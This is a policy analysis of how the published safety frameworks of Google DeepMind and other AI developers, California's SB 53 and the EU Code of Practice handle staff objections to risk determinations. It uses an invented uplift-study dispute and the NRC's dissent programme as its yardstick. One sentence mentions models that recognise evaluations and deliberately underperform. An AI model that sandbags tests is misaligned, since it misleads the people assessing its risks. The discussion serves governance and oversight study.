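# Staff objection provisions in the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

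## What a staff objection provision is and how to test a framework for one

A safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI developer assesses and manages severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and sixteen companies promised to write such a document at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published one by December 2025, including Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. The frameworks differ considerably, but most include capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require further safeguards; evaluations to find out whether a model has reached them; protections against theft and misuse; and conditions under which the company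 will hold a model back.

A staff objection provision is a published rule for how an employee can object to a determination made under a safety framework, and how the company records, answers, escalates or discloses the objection. A determination is a decision made in applying the framework, such as whether a model's test results put it at a threshold. If they do, engineers add safeguards, and a second determination is whether the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, is low enough for release.

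### Why determinations rest on judgement

Such a rule matters mainly because deciding whether a model has reached a threshold usually takes judgment. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is a model that gives actors with low to medium resources "uplift" (added ability) in reference scenarios, resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale. The definition contains no percentage. Microsoft rates a model as medium risk if it gives an expert "some assistance" with a known weapon of this kind, and as high risk if it gives a medium-skilled person "meaningful uplift". In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds leave room for different models and contexts while understanding of these risks is at an early stage.

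xAI leans more on numerical benchmarks. That moves the judgement without removing it. One cyber threshold in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, is a model that solves, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Somebody still has to decide whether the challenges resemble real attacks, and whether the testers got the most out of the model.

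Test results are uncertain evidence. A score depends on the tools and computing power that testers give the model, and Google DeepMind tries to allow for what people will probably build around the model later. A model may also recognise a test and hold back. The weapons chapter of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

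Accounting for safeguards requires more estimates. To judge residual risk, Google DeepMind may consider how well the safeguards resist attack, how widely it will release the model, what rival models already offer and how often people have attempted misuse before. The company acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

### An invented case

In a hypothetical example, a developer runs an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Novices complete 62% of a biological task on average with the model and 41% without it. The evaluation lead, who ran the study, concludes that the result crosses the company's threshold for biological weapons. The reviewing body, a committee with the authority to decide, disagrees, so the model can go ahead without the further safeguards that crossing the threshold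 would require.

Both readings are defensible. The gap is 21 percentage points, and the novices with the model got about 50% further than the others. But with twenty people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points in individual scores, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 5 points to about 37. The lead can argue that even a gain near the bottom of that range matters because the possible harm is so large. Members of the committee can answer that the task covers only one stage of making a weapon, and that a novice who stops at 62% has not produced anything.

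The result also depends on the comparison group. Google DeepMind defines uplift against a baseline without generative AI. If the novices in the control group had used a rival's chatbot, the gap might well have been smaller, and the two sides could then disagree about whether this meant the model was safer or only that the world was already more dangerous. Further calculation will not settle whether 21 points on this task is "meaningful".

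### Three kinds of concern

The lead's options depend on the kind of concern. A noncompliance report is a claim that the company broke its own framework or the law, for example that the committee skipped an evaluation the framework requires or approved release before the results came in. A danger report is a claim that the company's activity puts the public at serious risk, whether or not anyone broke a rule. A professional disagreement is a claim that the committee followed the rules but judged wrongly. The lead in the invented case has a professional disagreement, because the committee read the study and had the authority to make the decision.

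Many companies have a reporting channel, an often anonymous way for staff to send a concern to someone inside the company. A channel set up for reports of noncompliance and danger can fail the lead even if everyone acts in good faith. The investigator may look for a breach, correctly find that the committee took every required step, and close the case without resolving the scientific question. The investigator may also be a lawyer or personnel specialist who is not qualified to reassess an uplift study. California's Senate Bill 53 gives companies more reason to focus on compliance, because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

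Recasting the complaint as a danger report does not help much, because the lead may not believe that release endangers the public. The lead may think only that the evidence meets the definition and that the company should therefore add the safeguards it promised, and may be only 65% confident of that. Someone in that position, if required to give evidence of serious danger, may be tempted to overstate the case or drop it. Anonymity is valuable to someone who reports misconduct, but it works poorly here because the argument depends on details that colleagues would recognise at once, and reviewers cannot easily question an author they cannot identify.

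These concerns can overlap. A committee that dismissed a clear result might have breached a duty to assess risk properly, and a disagreement about help with a pandemic agent can also be a report of danger. If a company opens its channel to any concern, the lead can submit the objection there, but that alone does not require anyone to address its substance.

### Five questions

The test for each framework has five questions. An answer is yes only if published wording covers professional disagreement with a determination; a general invitation to speak up is not enough.

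1. Can the objection reach someone other than the decision-maker? If the evaluation lead can only write back to the reviewing body, the people who made the judgement also judge the complaint.
2. Does the company record the objection with the determination? An executive who opens the file a year later should find the approval and, next to it, the lead's reasons against it. An email in somebody's inbox does not count.
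3. Must a named person answer it? A named office will do, such as the chief scientist's. The answer has to meet the argument, which here means explaining why 21 points falls short of the threshold.
4. Can the objector take it higher? The route upward has to carry the dissent. A duty to forward evaluation results to senior management may bring them the 62% and the 41% without the lead's reading of the two figures.
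5. Does the company disclose the objection's existence outside? One line in the model's safety report, or a note to a regulator, would be enough. It need not contain the lead's name or any hazardous detail.

A company could pass all five of these tests and still release the model over the lead's objection. Disclosure probably has the strongest case against it, because evaluators who expect outsiders to read their dissent may write for that audience, and managers may discourage dissent to keep it out of the public record.

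The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear plants, has a procedure that can serve as a yardstick. According to the agency's page, NRC's *Values*, its Differing Professional Opinion Program lets employees and contractors contest an established position. Three people, one of them chosen by the employee, review the issue independently, and the employee can appeal the eventual decision to the Executive Director for Operations. The programme's directive, NRC (2023), gives further details. Neither the objector's immediate supervisor nor the next one up may chair the panel. The deciding official, normally the head of the office where the disputed document originated, must give the objector a written decision with reasons. The appeal is important because the panel's advice does not bind that official. The agency keeps the case file for 30 years, and staff must enclose it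 when a disputed document goes to the commissioners. Management decides whether to publish, though the objector can request publication. Allegations of misconduct go to the Inspector General instead, and anonymous submissions go to a separate allegations programme. The answer is a clear yes on four of the five questions and a qualified yes on disclosure.

An AI developer might object that such a process is too slow. The 2023 directive set a goal of 135 business days for a decision, or roughly half a year, and the developer may have released another model by then. In *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026), Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, also said that the agency had been slow to resolve disputes, and that many of them were not very significant for safety. Staff use the programme, together with a companion procedure for documents still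 in draft, about ten times a year or less. Under a revision of March 2026, the agency ranks each dispute by its safety significance and aims to decide differing professional opinions within 11 to 21 business days. Two pilot cases took 7.5 business days on average, but both concerned drafts, so it is not yet clear whether a full panel review can meet the new limit.

A written record also lets outsiders ask to see staff objections and management's responses. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray asked the NRC for all differing professional opinions and objections to drafts that related to its current overhaul of nuclear regulation, along with management's response to each.

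All five questions presuppose retaliation protection, a promise or legal duty not to punish a person for raising a concern. If employees expect to be punished for using a procedure, few will use it, and the lack of objections will look like agreement. A written promise may not be enough to change that expectation. The NRC forbids reprisal and tells managers not to count participation in the programme against anyone in a performance appraisal. Yet Utility Dive reported on an unredacted agency study that included a 2016 survey of employees who had used the process, and all the respondents felt excluded from work activities and passed over for advancement. The survey must have been small, given how rarely anyone uses the procedure, and it recorded what people felt, which is weaker evidence than a count of promotions. The result is still a bad sign for a process with this much written protection.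 A company that offers no protection therefore gets little credit for a yes on any of the five questions, though protection alone does not require anyone to consider the objection.

### The texts under test

The test applies to these documents:

| Company | Document | Version and date |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | *Frontier Safety Framework* | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Microsoft | *Frontier Governance Framework* | Text current in December 2025 |
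| Meta | *Frontier AI Framework* | Text current in December 2025 |
| xAI | *Risk Management Framework* | Text current in December 2025, and the 2026 text |
| Amazon | *Frontier Model Safety Framework* | Text current in December 2025 |

The December 2025 entries follow METR's list, which gives no version numbers for those four companies. Developers revise these documents often. Google DeepMind published version 1.0 in May 2024, 2.0 in February 2025, 3.0 in September 2025 and 3.1 in April 2026. An answer to any of the five questions therefore applies to one dated version and may not be true of the next.

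The test also covers only what the companies have published, and internal practice may differ. One company may keep a log of its evaluators' doubts without mentioning it in the framework, and another may publish a procedure that its staff have never heard of. A "no" therefore means that the published text contains no staff objection provision. It is harder to infer from this what the company does in practice.

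## What the law requires companies to offer staff who raise concerns

The two legal texts most relevant to what the five companies offer their staff are California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protects staff who report a danger or a breach of the act. The Code is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It comes closer than SB 53 to covering professional disagreement because it mentions challenging risk decisions, though only in a list of examples.

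### Whom SB 53 protects, and for what

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) puts further duties on "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for lab staff, lists Google and xAI among the developers that the Californian and European rules govern. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon far exceed the revenue figure, so whether SB 53 covers them depends on how much computing power went into their largest models.

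The protections cover a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, so the definition clearly includes someone who runs biological uplift studies, but it may not include a product engineer who happens to read one. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, but a later version removed that protection. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators, the change excludes third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

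A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows either that the developer is putting the public in "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk or that it has violated the act. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the act lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

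The employee can take the report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract or policy to prevent the report. If the employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal or other reprisal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court deciding on temporary relief must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees.

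California's general whistleblower law still covers staff outside the definition. Kodama and Chen explain that it protects any California-based employee who reasonably believes that the employer has broken a statute, including SB 53. However, SB 53 does not give staff outside the definition a right to report a danger that breaks no law.

### The anonymous channel and the penalties

Large developers must also run a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report the same two kinds of concern anonymously. The threshold is lower here, as the employee need only believe in good faith that the information indicates a danger or a violation. The developer must update the reporter monthly on the status of its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter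 accuses of wrongdoing. Luskin (2025) criticised the act's whistleblower provisions but credited it with recognising that employees need a secure channel and regular reminders of their rights.

This process brings a concern to the directors without the reporter having to push it, but it is slow for a release decision. A committee could approve a model in January, and the directors might first read about the concern in March. The monthly update also does not have to address the merits of the concern. A message that the investigation has closed and the company took no action would apparently satisfy the law's wording.

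Very little of this will reach the public. Reports to the Attorney General are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual summary, but only an anonymised, aggregated one.

SB 53 also gives legal force to safety frameworks. A large developer must publish a framework and then "implement" and "comply with" it. If the developer breaks its own framework, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if a developer fails to provide a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Retaliation does not carry this penalty, so an employee who suffers it has to rely on a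 lawsuit or on other law.

The statute requires a framework to address ten topics, including how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model, and its internal governance practices for carrying out its processes. A framework can cover all ten without describing what happens when an evaluator disagrees.

### The evaluation lead in California

In the invented case, the lead thinks that a gain from 41% to 62% on a biological task crosses the company's threshold, and the committee thinks it does not. The lead is a covered employee, at least if the job is in California. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where SB 53 probably does not help an evaluator.)

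If the lead files a danger report while unsure that there is a danger, the report probably fails the reasonable-cause test. The study measured novices on one stage of making a weapon, which falls short of showing expert-level help with an attack that kills or injures more than 50 people. The report would be more likely to pass at a company that defines its threshold by expected harm, as Google DeepMind does. An evaluator there who believes that a model adds expected harm "at severe scale" already believes something close to what the statute requires.

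The definition of catastrophic risk also bears on the dispute over the control group. It excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". The committee could therefore cite a textbook to invoke the exclusion, but not a rival's chatbot.

A noncompliance report is more promising. The framework promises safeguards at the threshold, and the company has not added them. If the lead is right that the model has reached the threshold, the company is violating its framework and therefore SB 53. The company would answer that its framework leaves that decision to the committee, and that the committee has made it. SB 53 does not specify whose reading of a threshold counts. The lead needs reasonable cause, not proof, so a careful memo alleging the violation might earn protection even if the Attorney General would never bring the case. However,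 the lead would have to accuse colleagues of a violation in order to contest a scientific judgement.

The lead might also object when the company publishes the assessment summary that SB 53 requires at release and reports that the model stayed below the threshold. But the ban on misleading statements exempts statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable under the circumstances. If the committee sincerely holds a defensible view, it can publish that view without mentioning that the person who ran the study disagrees.

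SB 53 offers the lead nothing if the memo says only what the lead thinks, that 21 points is meaningful uplift and the committee has set the bar too high. The lead has no right to file the memo or to receive an update on it. If a manager later moves the lead to other work, the favourable burden of proof doesn't help, because the memo was not a protected report. Kodama and Chen advise staff to consider consulting a lawyer before using even an internal reporting channel. That is sensible for a whistleblower, but it is a strange first step for a scientist who thinks a committee has misread a confidence interval.

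### The EU Code's measure on risk culture

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers "systemic risk", roughly the large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. Measure 8.3 commits signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for managing these risks adopt "a reasoned and balanced approach".

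Seven "examples of indicators" follow. One is "allowing clear communication and challenge of decisions concerning systemic risk". Others include incentives and independence that encourage unbiased assessment, anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that staff use.

The wording about challenge fits the evaluation lead's case exactly, because the lead wants to challenge a decision about systemic risk and does not have to allege a danger or a breach. SB 53 has no comparable wording. How much the wording about challenge obliges a company to do is a separate question.

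Kodama and Chen list open challenge of risk decisions among the things that signatories "are required to" allow. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes internal challenge as an example of how providers might foster the expected culture. CSET's reading is closer to the text. Measure 8.3 introduces its items as "examples" and joins them with "and/or". The drafters could have made challenge compulsory by using the word "including", which the Code's glossary defines as introducing a minimum set of required items.

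The stronger reading has some support, because the Code directs readers to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. A signatory that forbade its evaluators to question a determination would struggle to claim a healthy risk culture just because it sent staff an annual email about whistleblowing. Even so, "allowing" challenge requires little. A company has allowed it if the lead speaks for five minutes at the committee's meeting and the committee moves on without recording or answering the objection.

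The Code's example of non-retaliation does not help the lead much either. It covers a person who gives information about systemic risks to the competent authorities, but does not mention someone who argues with the committee internally.

Other parts of the chapter come close to requiring a record of dissent. Before release, a signatory must send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Model Report on the model's risks. Measure 7.2 requires the report to describe how the company decided to proceed, including whether outside actors and independent external evaluators influenced the decision, but not whether internal evaluators disagreed. Measure 7.3 requires all relevant evaluation results and how the company scored them, so the AI Office would see the 62% and the 41% but not necessarily the lead's interpretation of them. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of "key decisions"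 in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. A thorough company might well include objections in that record, but the measure does not require it.

One step a company can take to satisfy Measure 8.1 is to have a senior executive who does not also run research or product development monitor systemic risk. That executive would be a sensible person for the lead to send the memo to, but the Code gives the lead no right of appeal to anyone. Its list of what a framework must contain also does not include an explanation of how staff can challenge decisions.

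### Which companies signed

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as signatories to the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list.

Meta still has to comply with the AI Act. Kodama and Chen explain that a company that declines to sign the Code must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, such as comparing its own measures with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information. Meta's measures could therefore be compared with Measure 8.3, although Meta has not committed to it.

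The AI Office gained powers to investigate and enforce these obligations on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, the office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". In such a dialogue, it could ask a signatory how evaluators contest a determination. The company's answer might be more informative than its published framework, though the public might not see it.

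### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive provides enforceable protection against retaliation. According to a guide by Koivula and Koch on a website about the AI Act, the directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees, a much wider group than SB 53's covered employees. They can report inside the organisation or to national authorities and, in certain situations, go public.

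The AI Office also has its own reporting tool. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the independent experts who chaired the chapter's drafting had recommended one because they saw whistleblower protection as a remaining legal gap. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office acknowledges a report within seven working days and normally gives feedback on follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

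The directive protects a wide range of people, but only when they report breaches, and a mistaken judgement about uplift is not obviously a breach. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so the evaluation lead could argue that the committee's assessment was poor enough to violate that duty. That would be a serious allegation to base on a result that both sides can reasonably defend.

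### New York and Congress

New York came close to having a broader protection. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. The amended version of 27 March 2026 removed that section, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

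The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes an account of their internal governance. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The act gives the lead no dedicated route for raising any kind of concern, but a new office in the state's financial regulator can write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements.

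Federal whistleblower protection for AI staff remains a proposal. In August 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged Congress to expand the bills before it. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. None of this gives the lead a legal right to contest the committee's decision.

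### Why the laws produced reporting channels

The complaints that prompted these protections were largely about staff being kept from speaking. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The natural remedy for such restrictions is a right to speak and protection from punishment, which does not require anyone to consider and answer a technical objection.

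California's expert working group on frontier models observed that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and suggested that legislators consider protecting reports of more than illegal conduct. SB 53 does this by covering serious dangers and by making compliance with a safety framework a legal duty, but a reporter still has to allege a danger or a violation.

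Industry groups thought even that was too broad. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked for a "brightline threshold" in comments reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They argued that in research there may be "significant disagreement on what actions constitute risk". The evaluation lead faces this kind of disagreement, which the groups gave as a reason to narrow the protection. Legislators were already cutting the bill to meet opposition. They removed independent audits and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, so a right to contest ordinary scientific judgements would have been hard to pass.

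The demand for a bright-line rule is a reasonable argument against whistleblower rights, up to a point, because a court may have to decide whether an employee's belief in a danger was reasonable. It is a much weaker argument against a procedure for recording dissent, which could apply whenever an evaluator who worked on a determination files a signed objection to it. The company can record the objection and reply without first settling who is right. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for differing professional opinions has worked roughly this way for years.

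But the NRC wrote that procedure for its own staff. A legislature that imposed a similar procedure on AI companies would be regulating how they deliberate, which SB 53 largely avoids. The committee's analysis calls the bill "very light-touch". Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but they do not have to meet a particular standard. The EU Code is more prescriptive about evaluations and reports, but it also lets companies choose their own methods for risk culture.

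A company could still give staff an enforceable right to an answer by writing one into its framework. For example, it could promise to reply in writing to an evaluator's signed objection before releasing a model. If a large developer made that promise and released the model without replying, it would violate its framework and could face a penalty under SB 53. The evaluator could report the violation with full protection, even if the science behind the objection was uncertain. The risk of a penalty also gives the company a reason not to make the promise.

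## Google DeepMind's framework and its internal safety councils

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has no staff objection provision. It contains no reporting channel for employees, no requirement to record dissent and no promise against retaliation. The company requires approval before it releases a model that has reached a threshold, but it identifies the approver only as "the appropriate governance function". An earlier version named three councils that might approve part of the process, but Google DeepMind removed the names in September 2025.

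Version 3.1 appears to be the current text. It was still the latest version on Google DeepMind's own list in July. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) still reported its changes as news in late September, and Google's October report on the Gemini 4 Argon model uses a category that version 3.1 introduced.

Some developers, including Anthropic, publish a separate document for California's SB 53. Google DeepMind links to Anthropic's in the first footnote of version 3.1 of its own framework, but the page where it lists that framework shows no equivalent for Google. Version 3.1 is therefore probably the text that SB 53 requires Google to follow, although Google could have published a separate document elsewhere.

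### From a test result to a release

Google DeepMind's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 of its framework added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not severe. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities and the company believes they could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. An evaluator may think an update needs fresh testing when colleagues do not. If the evaluator is overruled, there will be no test results for that update to support an objection.

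The tests are "early warning evaluations", which Google DeepMind builds around specific threats. The uplift study in the invented case could be one of them. For each Critical Capability Level, the company also sets an alert threshold, a slightly earlier point that signals that a model may reach the level before the next assessment. If the threshold were a gain of 15 percentage points, the 21-point gain in the study would trigger the alert.

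The company then has to assess how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level, "involving internal and external experts as needed". The evaluation lead is an internal expert, but somebody else decides whether the lead is needed. The assessment informs a response plan, which may include "updating the alert threshold" if the company judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the level. The committee could, for example, move the threshold from 15 points to 25. That may be sensible, because a cautious threshold will sometimes trigger an alert too early. But the lead might well want to contest the change, and version 3.1 does not require anyone to record a contrary view.

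The amount of review that follows depends on where the committee places the model:

| Finding | What the company must do | Approval before external release |
|---|---|---|
| The model has reached the Critical Capability Level | Add safeguards, assess residual risk, write a safety case | The "appropriate governance function" |
| It has reached only the Tracked Capability Level | Add safeguards, assess residual risk | The "appropriate governance function" |
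| It has reached neither | Nothing further under the framework | None specified |

In the invented case, the lead objects to a finding that the model has reached neither level, which is the finding that gets the least scrutiny. Google DeepMind considers such a model an acceptable risk, and the rule about the governance function does not apply to it. The framework does not specify who makes the finding. The approval step therefore guards against careless release of a model that everyone agrees is dangerous, but it does much less to catch a mistaken finding that a model is not dangerous.

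The committee could compromise by conceding that 21 points is worth some precautions and placing the model at the Tracked Capability Level. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches this level if it gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that creates a material risk of attacks causing significant, but not severe, harm. The lead might accept that decision, or might think the committee chose the lower level to avoid writing a safety case. An outsider reading the result would not learn that anyone had argued for the higher level.

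Version 3.1 also affects the dispute about the control group because it defines uplift relative to a baseline without generative AI. The committee therefore cannot cite a rival's chatbot to argue that the model is below the threshold, but it can raise the chatbot later, when Google DeepMind assesses residual risk. At that stage, Google DeepMind may consider whether other public models have the same capability and weaker safeguards. If they do, it regards the added risk from its own release as probably low. The lead could therefore win the argument about the threshold but lose the release decision on a point that the uplift study did not measure.

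If the committee agreed that the model had reached the Critical Capability Level, the company would have to support its release with a safety case, which Google DeepMind defines as "an assessable argument" showing how safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. A safety case would be a good place for an objection, since a doubter can point to the step that fails and the approver can read the doubt next to the claim. Version 3.1 does not call for safety cases to include contrary views.

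These disputes are also partly about values. In its note on subjective analysis, Google DeepMind also describes weighing safeguards against risk as "balancing safety with innovation". An evaluator and a committee could disagree about that balance even if they agreed on every number in the study.

A footnote allows the company to skip the capability assessment for a low-risk external release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the residual risk. The company may revise a safety case based on monitoring after a release, and material revisions go back to the governance function. Google DeepMind also aims to inform governments if a model at a Critical Capability Level poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Neither provision applies in the invented case, because the committee placed the model below both levels and it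 therefore has no safety case.

The biological thresholds focus on misuse by outsiders, so their deployment safeguards apply only to external releases. For misalignment and the model's ability to speed up AI research, the governance function must also approve high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research. An evaluator who objected to colleagues using the model inside Google would therefore have a decision to contest only if the objection concerned one of those two risks.

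### The governance section

The framework's governance section is one paragraph of three sentences. Google DeepMind writes that it has a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure" and has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization". The structure includes "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures to ensure appropriate oversight". An outside reviewer calls the section "thin" in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

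The closest thing to a route for the lead in version 3.1 is the phrase "escalation procedures". It probably means that reviewers pass difficult cases to a more senior body, as legal and compliance departments commonly do, in which case the lead's study might reach that body without the lead's objection to how the committee read it. The phrase could instead mean that anyone who takes part in a review can take a dispute to a more senior body. The paragraph doesn't specify who can start an escalation, who receives it or how long they have to respond. An employee whose manager refused to pass on an objection could not cite the paragraph to show that the manager had broken a rule.

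Elsewhere in version 3.1, "escalation" concerns AI models, as when Google DeepMind lists "monitoring and escalation" among its possible safeguards against a model that misbehaves. Employees appear mostly as experts whom the company may consult, as users of its internal models, or as a security risk. To protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the company recommends measures that may include background checks and dedicated teams for insider risk. These precautions are reasonable, but Google DeepMind has published less about how it would handle an employee who thinks a model is unsafe than about how it would handle one who might steal it.

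Google DeepMind added the governance paragraph a few months after SB 53 took effect, and the paragraph's three sentences may be enough to meet the law's requirement on internal governance. The EU Code encourages staff to challenge risk decisions openly, but version 3.1 of the framework does not mention this.

### How the councils' names disappeared

The framework has gone through four versions, and only one of them named any approving bodies:

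| Version | Approval of a response plan | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 17 May 2024 | No approver named | No approver named |
| 2.0, 4 February 2025 | Bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Trust & Compliance Council | The "appropriate corporate governance body" |
| 3.0, 22 September 2025 | No approval mentioned | The "appropriate governance function" |
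| 3.1, 17 April 2026 | No approval mentioned | The "appropriate governance function" |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was preliminary, and the company hoped to implement it by early 2025. It did not specify how the company would handle warnings internally. Google DeepMind wrote only that it was exploring policies for alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" when, for example, a model reached an evaluation threshold.

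Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) introduced the three councils, which were to review and approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. The company did not name the body that would approve the safety case before release. In a post about the new version, Google DeepMind (2025) said that a model would be generally released only if this body approved the safety case.

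In version 3.0, Google DeepMind dropped the names and kept the response plan, but no longer mentioned anyone approving it. The company also removed the AGI Safety Council's job, under version 2.0, of periodically reviewing how the company was implementing the framework. Instead, it promised to assess its own adherence at least once a year and have the "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the result.

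Google DeepMind now requires approval in more situations than it did in early 2025, but it publishes less about who gives that approval. Version 2.0 required approval only before a model became generally available. Version 3.0 extended the requirement to all external releases, and to large-scale internal use of models that had reached a threshold for AI research. Version 3.1 extended it to the new lower tier.

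*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0 as the company's most comprehensive approach yet. It described the new thresholds and the wider use of safety case reviews but did not mention the removal of the councils, even though Helen King co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council.

An innocent explanation is that companies rearrange their committees, and a company that names a committee in its framework has to revise the framework whenever the committee changes. Since SB 53 took effect, a company could also be breaking the law if a council named in its framework failed to carry out a review. But version 2.0 already avoided most of this trouble, because the words "such as" and "and/or" let Google DeepMind choose which council would act, or use another body.

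For an employee, the loss is mainly practical. Version 2.0 gave staff no right to object, but the lead could have looked up the AGI Safety Council, found out who ran it and written to that person as a likely approver of the response plan. Under version 3.1, the lead has to ask around inside the company to find out who the governance function is, and may not want to ask members of a committee that has just overruled them.

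Google DeepMind also rewrote the biological threshold. In version 2.0, a model reached it if it significantly assisted a low-resourced actor with "dual-use scientific protocols" and this substantially increased the actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. An uplift study measures the first part of that definition fairly directly. Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, the test is whether uplift results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". To get from 21 points on one task to expected harm, someone has to estimate how many people would try to make a weapon, how far they would get and how much damage they would do. The newer wording may better describe what matters, but it gives the committee and the lead more to disagree about.

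### The councils and forums

Google has described several bodies that could plausibly hear an objection like the lead's. Two have "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in their names, which roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

| Body | Remit | Known members | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles | Co-chairs Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Advises; possible approver of response plans under version 2.0 |
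| AGI Safety Council | Analyses extreme risks from AGI and recommends safety measures | Led by Shane Legg | Recommends; possible approver of response plans under version 2.0 |
| Trust & Compliance Council | Not described in version 2.0 | None named there | Possible approver of response plans under version 2.0 |
| Launch Review forum | Reviews Google DeepMind's model launches | None named | Approves model releases |
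| AGI Futures Council | Considers the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI | Google's senior managers and Alphabet directors | Recommends |

Google's descriptions of these bodies include no voting rules, minutes or dissenting opinions. An outsider cannot tell whether the bodies decide by majority, by consensus or at the chair's discretion, or whether an overruled member can have an objection recorded.

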